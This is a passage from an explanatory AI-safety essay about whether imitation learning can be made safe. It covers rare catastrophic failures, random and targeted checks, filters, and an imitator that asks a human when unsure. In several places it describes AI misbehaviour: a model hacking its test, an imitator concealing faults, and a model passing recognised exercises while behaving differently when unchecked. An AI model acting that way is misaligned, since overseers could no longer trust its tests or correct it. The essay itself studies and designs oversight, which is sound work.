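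The copies may also face situations that the operator never has. *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether large numbers of imitations, running much faster than humans, could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. One objection was that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so their imitations might not be either. A reliable clerk might make terrible decisions if given control over a country's defences. Yudkowsky similarly doubted that a copy of a good person would remain good as a small part of an enormous bureaucracy.

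A better distinguisher would not solve this problem. If the operator would panic and cause a disaster, an accurate imitator would do the same, and the distinguisher would have no basis for flagging it. Developers could test operators in realistic exercises, or use the imitator only for work in which people have a long record of good judgement. But that limit would exclude many of the uses that make a large, fast workforce attractive.

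### One catastrophe in a million rounds

Suppose the operator never causes a catastrophe, and the distinguisher recognises every one. The imitator behaves exactly like the operator, except that it causes a catastrophe once in a million rounds. In Christiano's game, a perfect copy scores 0 points per round on average, and a catastrophe scores −1, so the fault lowers the imitator's average score by a millionth of a point per round. The best distinguisher would be right 50.00005% of the time. The payoff varies by chance by about 1 point from round to round, so a developer would need roughly a trillion rounds to measure the average to within a millionth of a point.

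Likelihood training has much the same difficulty, because the fault lowers the average log probability of the human's actions by only about a millionth. The language model trained with VARL still hacked its test 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times the rate assumed here.

A distinguisher can also correct the fault directly if a catastrophe appears among the rounds it judges. The chance of at least one in 100,000 rounds is

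1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 = 9.5%

If an AI causes a catastrophe in one of every million rounds on average, its developers would need to judge about 3 million rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they judge 100,000 rounds and find none, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

Random checks in everyday use would take even longer to reveal the fault. If people checked 0.001% of decisions, Christiano's example rate, collecting 100,000 checks would take 10 billion decisions, and about 10,000 of those would be catastrophic. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* explains the general problem. When people check 1% of decisions, the system makes 99 bad decisions on average before the one that brings a correction, and when they check 0.001%, it makes 99,999.

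Training may still remove behaviour that never appears in the samples. An imitator that has learned not to steal small sums may also be less likely to steal large ones, and there is no obvious reason why a network that has learned what the operator does would choose a disaster at random. Developers would then be relying on how the network generalises, which the average reward does not measure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that including acceptable behaviour in a training objective gives only an average-case guarantee, which fails if situations in deployment differ from those in training.

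### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Developers can improve on random checks by choosing which decisions to examine. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions, of which 1,000 are catastrophic, and people have time to check 10,000. Random checks would find 0.01 catastrophes on average. If another AI could pick out a million suspicious decisions that included 900 of the catastrophes, checking 10,000 of those at random would find 9 on average.

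In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail at simulated driving and at controlling a simulated humanoid. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used failures of weaker versions. Random testing needed 198 times as many samples as their method to find failures in one task and 3,100 times as many in the other. The method depends on the finished agent failing in similar circumstances to the weaker ones, which might not be true of an imitator that had learned to conceal its faults.

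Researchers have also developed ways to estimate how often language models misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query with far fewer samples than repeated questioning would need, though the method still requires a judge that can recognise harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's simulations of everyday use become too coarse when the behaviour is rare enough. Its own method found prompts that made language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how likely this was. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts, so a rate measured for one use of a model may be badly wrong for another.

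Another option is to test the imitator in constructed situations. If it acts catastrophically in one kind of emergency that arises once in a million rounds, a single realistic exercise could reveal the fault. Exercises would not help if the failures were random lapses that were equally likely in any situation. They also have to be convincing. *Handling adversarial errors* describes how training could select a model that performs well only because its survival depends on it. Such a model would pass any exercise it recognised, but might behave differently once the selection pressure was gone or when it had another way to survive.

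*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) combined constructed failures with a filter. A language model suggested continuations of stories, and a classifier rejected any in which someone was injured. Contractors used a software tool to help them find injuries that the classifier had missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. After this training, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. They could still find failures, even though an injury in a story is much easier to recognise than a subtle plan to gain power. The researchers could set the classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious without making the accepted continuations much worse.

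Christiano also wanted to block actions that the distinguisher classified as probably the machine's. Suppose a filter catches 99% of catastrophic actions and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary ones. The catastrophe rate would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million, but the filter would also stop about 10,000 ordinary actions for each catastrophic action. Reviewing them all would take the operator 1,000 times as much work as checking 0.001% of decisions.

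It would be hard to reach 99% with the same distinguisher that supplies the reward, because the catastrophes that remain after training are mainly the ones this distinguisher misses. A separately trained filter of a different design would probably catch more, as such classifiers did in Pathak and Dufour's experiments.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Sampling and filtering both require someone to recognise a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed an imitator that avoids unfamiliar actions without being shown any catastrophes. It keeps a list of possible models of the human, each weighted by how well it has predicted the human so far, and then repeats these steps:

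1. Select the models that still have substantial weight.
2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
3. Choose an action with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the human to act instead.

Suppose one model predicts that the human would do A 90% of the time and B 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator does A 60% of the time and B 10%, and asks the human the other 30%. As the models' predictions converge, it asks less often.

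If the selected models include the true model of the human, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action by itself than the human would be. The human also makes some of the decisions, so overall each action is at most twice as likely as it would be if the human made all of them. If the human's chance of taking a catastrophic action were at most one in a billion in any situation, the chance with the imitator would be at most two in a billion per decision. This bound holds no matter how few catastrophes anyone has seen.

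Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help in an average of about 487 steps per run, and no client left.

They also proved a guarantee for harm that builds up over many decisions. An event that is sufficiently unlikely with the human in charge stays unlikely with the imitator. But the guarantee is very weak. With the settings from the travel agency, and all models equally likely at the start, the bound is informative only if the event's probability under the human has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The imitator did far better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees.

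The larger obstacle is that the list must contain an exact model of the human. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings. The travel agency met the condition only because they built the simulated human from the same half-million models that the imitator considered. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a related approach, "knows what it knows" learning, in which a predictor answers only when all the experts that have done well so far agree. It is hard to show that this works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or simple linear predictors, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for a large neural network.

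### Conditions for a safe version

| Condition | Claim it supports | Whether a method exists |
|---|---|---|
| The operator behaves acceptably in every situation the imitator will meet, and reliably enough for the number of copies | The operator would not cause a catastrophe | Partly. Developers can test operators and restrict the work, but they cannot observe people in situations that have never arisen. |
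| The distinguisher recognises harmful actions, including subtle ones, and developers have good reason to trust it | The distinguisher would notice | For obvious harm, probably. There is no general solution to informed oversight. |
| Training either meets enough rare failures to correct them or prevents unfamiliar actions | Training removes catastrophic behaviour | Partly. Targeted searches work in simulators, and asking when unsure has a proof that needs an exact model of the human. |
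| The imitator cannot gain by influencing its judge or by planning beyond the current task | Training removes catastrophic behaviour without encouraging new kinds | For single decisions, Christiano's payoffs are a reasonable design. Long tasks have no established method. |
| The imitator behaves the same way when nobody is checking | Safe behaviour continues in use | Unpredictable checks help, provided they continue. No method can yet guarantee it for a capable model. |

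These conditions are less strict if no single mistake can do much damage. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano preferred systems that could survive a small number of failures, even at the worst possible moment. For example, an imitator that prepares payments might need a person's approval for any large transfer. Its failures would then do little damage, and people could use the ones they discovered as training data. This would not work for irreversible decisions, because the first failure might leave no chance to correct the system.
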